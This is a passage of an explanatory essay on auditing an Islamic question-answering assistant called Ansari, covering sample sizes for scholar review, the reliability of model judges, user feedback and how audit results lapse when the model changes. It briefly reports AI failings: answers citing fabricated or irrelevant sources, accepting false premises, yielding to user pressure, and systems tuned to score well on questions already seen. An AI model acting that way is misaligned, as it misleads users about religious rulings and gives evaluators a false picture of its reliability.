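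A simple random sample may include too few answers from small groups. If 1% of conversations are in Malay, a sample of 299 would contain about three of them. Auditors can draw extra answers from small groups and then weight the results to get the overall rate, but each group needs its own sample. Four types of question in five languages make 20 groups. At 299 answers each, that is 5,980 answers, or about 1,000 hours for each scholar who rates them all. A small project would have to concentrate on groups where mistakes are likely or serious, such as divorce questions in its main languages.

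### Letting a model do the rating

A model could rate all 5,980 answers in much less time. Elbadry and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compare each fatwa-style answer with the original fatwa and award up to ten points:

| What the model scores | Points |
|---|---|
| The central ruling and its main justification | 4 |
| Conditions and exceptions | 2 |
| Accuracy in doctrine and fact | 2 |
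| Clear Arabic | 1 |
| A direct answer in a suitable form | 1 |

To test this judge, two expert annotators scored 200 answers with the same rubric. The model's scores correlated at 0.92 with the experts' average and typically differed from it by about 0.6 points. The experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.84). But some of the 200 answers were to questions about ordinary financial reports, and Elbadry and colleagues don't give a separate figure for fatwas. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the answers range from very bad to very good, as these did.

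The scores also depended on which model judged the answers. When GPT-4o rated the same fatwa answers, the average for Gemma 3 27B rose from 5.18 to 7.35, while the average for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 4.74 to 2.24. Elbadry and colleagues stress that the best and worst models stayed in the same groups. That may be enough to rank systems, but a user wants to know how often a particular system is wrong.

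The rubric mostly ignores citations. The judge scores the ruling rather than the evidence behind it, and can flag fabricated or misleading sources only if they distort the ruling. The patient's answer could still get ten points if it gave the right ruling but cited an irrelevant verse. Elbadry and colleagues leave checking the cited verses and hadith to future work.

Mushtaq and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check the references in 150 essays, using a Qur'an lookup and web search. It marked each reference as confirmed, partly confirmed, unverified or refuted. An earlier version of Ansari scored 3.32 out of 5 for its use of sources, and GPT-4o scored 3.38.

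The study's results also depended on how the essays were judged. When the judge scored essays individually, GPT-4o scored higher than Ansari on Islamic accuracy, 3.93 to 3.68. When it compared the essays side by side, it chose Ansari's as the most accurate for 42 of the 50 topics. Both results could be right if Ansari was usually better but occasionally much worse. Only one person reviewed the judge's output, and they made no changes.

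Other comparisons of model judges with human raters give similar reasons for caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the judges Atif and colleagues tried, agreed with people fairly well in English (alpha 0.73) but poorly in Arabic (0.46). Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli report that people agreed with their model judge 94% of the time, but if most answers are good, a judge that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. Newer models may be better judges, but someone would have to test them against scholars to find out.

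A model is more useful for deciding which answers scholars should read. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and the model flags 40 of them along with 38 sound ones. The flags alone would put the error rate at 7.8%, when it is really 5%. If scholars read the 78 flagged citations and a random 200 of the other 922, they would confirm the 40 and probably find about two of the ten that the model missed. Scaling those two up to all 922 and adding the 40 gives an estimate close to the true 50, and the scholars read 278 citations instead of 1,000. The estimate is less precise than a full review because it would change noticeably if they found one or four unsupported citations in the random sample instead of two.

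### What users report

Feedback from users costs less than either method. Kadous and colleagues reviewed 1,914 entries, of which 85.5% were positive and 11.8% negative. They describe the remaining 2.7% as serious and give their number as "28 cases". These figures are inconsistent, because 28 is 1.5% of 1,914, and 2.7% would be about 52.

Whichever figure is right, it isn't an error rate, because users choose whether to send feedback and most probably don't. If each entry came from a different conversation and the log covered Ansari's whole history, only about 1.4% of conversations would have produced an entry.

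Most of the complaints were about faults that anyone can see. Users reported that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave incorrect information or didn't answer the question. In one serious case, it gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan, which a user could check against a calendar. Feedback is a good way to find such problems, and developers can often fix them quickly.

A user who received the 1917 canon on cremation, or another school's ruling on the funeral prayer, would have had no reason to complain. A fall in complaints could therefore mean the system has become more accurate, or only that its mistakes have become harder to notice.

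Some users can spot more errors than others. Kadous and colleagues found that imams and teachers often use Ansari to prepare sermons and lessons. If the feedback form asked about religious training, the developers could read those users' complaints first and pass the doubtful ones to scholars. This would help them find errors but not estimate the overall error rate, because imams ask different questions from dental patients.

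### When an audit expires

An audit result applies only to the version of the system that the scholars tested. Ansari began with OpenAI's GPT models, then moved to Claude and later to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the version that produced the IslamicLegalBench results described earlier. The team has since switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it found faster, cheaper and better at combining passages into an answer, but those advantages don't show that the earlier scores still apply.

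An earlier switch from a Claude version to a Gemini version helped in one respect and hurt in another, so a user who knew only one of the results would have misjudged it. The Gemini version answered slightly fewer of the legal questions correctly, 64.5% compared with 66.9% for Claude. But it accepted a false premise in only 3.9% of the questions that contained one, compared with 9.8% for Claude.

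A system can also change while its model stays the same. On JaleesBench, which tests whether an assistant sticks to sound advice under pressure, adding one page of instructions raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84. The operators of the outside search services Ansari uses could also change a collection or its ranking without a new release of Ansari.

Published results should give the date, the model, the version of the instructions and the collections searched. After a major change to the system, scholars could rate 100 new answers before repeating the full audit. If the true error rate had risen to 3%, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The questions should be new each time, since developers can adjust a system to do well on questions they have seen.

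### One user with one question

If a current audit of Ansari found an unsupported citation in about 1% of its answers to fasting questions, the patient would have good reason to expect her answer to be sound before she opened either reference. In the earlier illustration, a lay reader's own check raised the share of supported citations only from 80% to 82%. That reader would have learned the 80% figure from an audit, and it is nearly everything she could learn without an expert.

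She can't learn from the audit whether hers is the one answer in a hundred. The audit's result is also an average across fasting questions, and hers may be harder than average. If she is ill or has a nutrient drip, the most relevant answers are those to people in her situation, and the sample may include only two of these or none.

Small error rates also add up over many questions. Someone who asks 200 questions a year, each with a 1% chance of a bad answer, has an 87% chance of getting at least one bad answer. She should expect about two a year and won't know which they are.

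How low the rate needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The patient could accept a 1% risk, because she can make up a day of fasting later if she learns the answer was wrong. A woman who asks whether her husband's words have ended their marriage has much more to lose, so a 1% rate would not be a good reason for her to avoid consulting the mufti.
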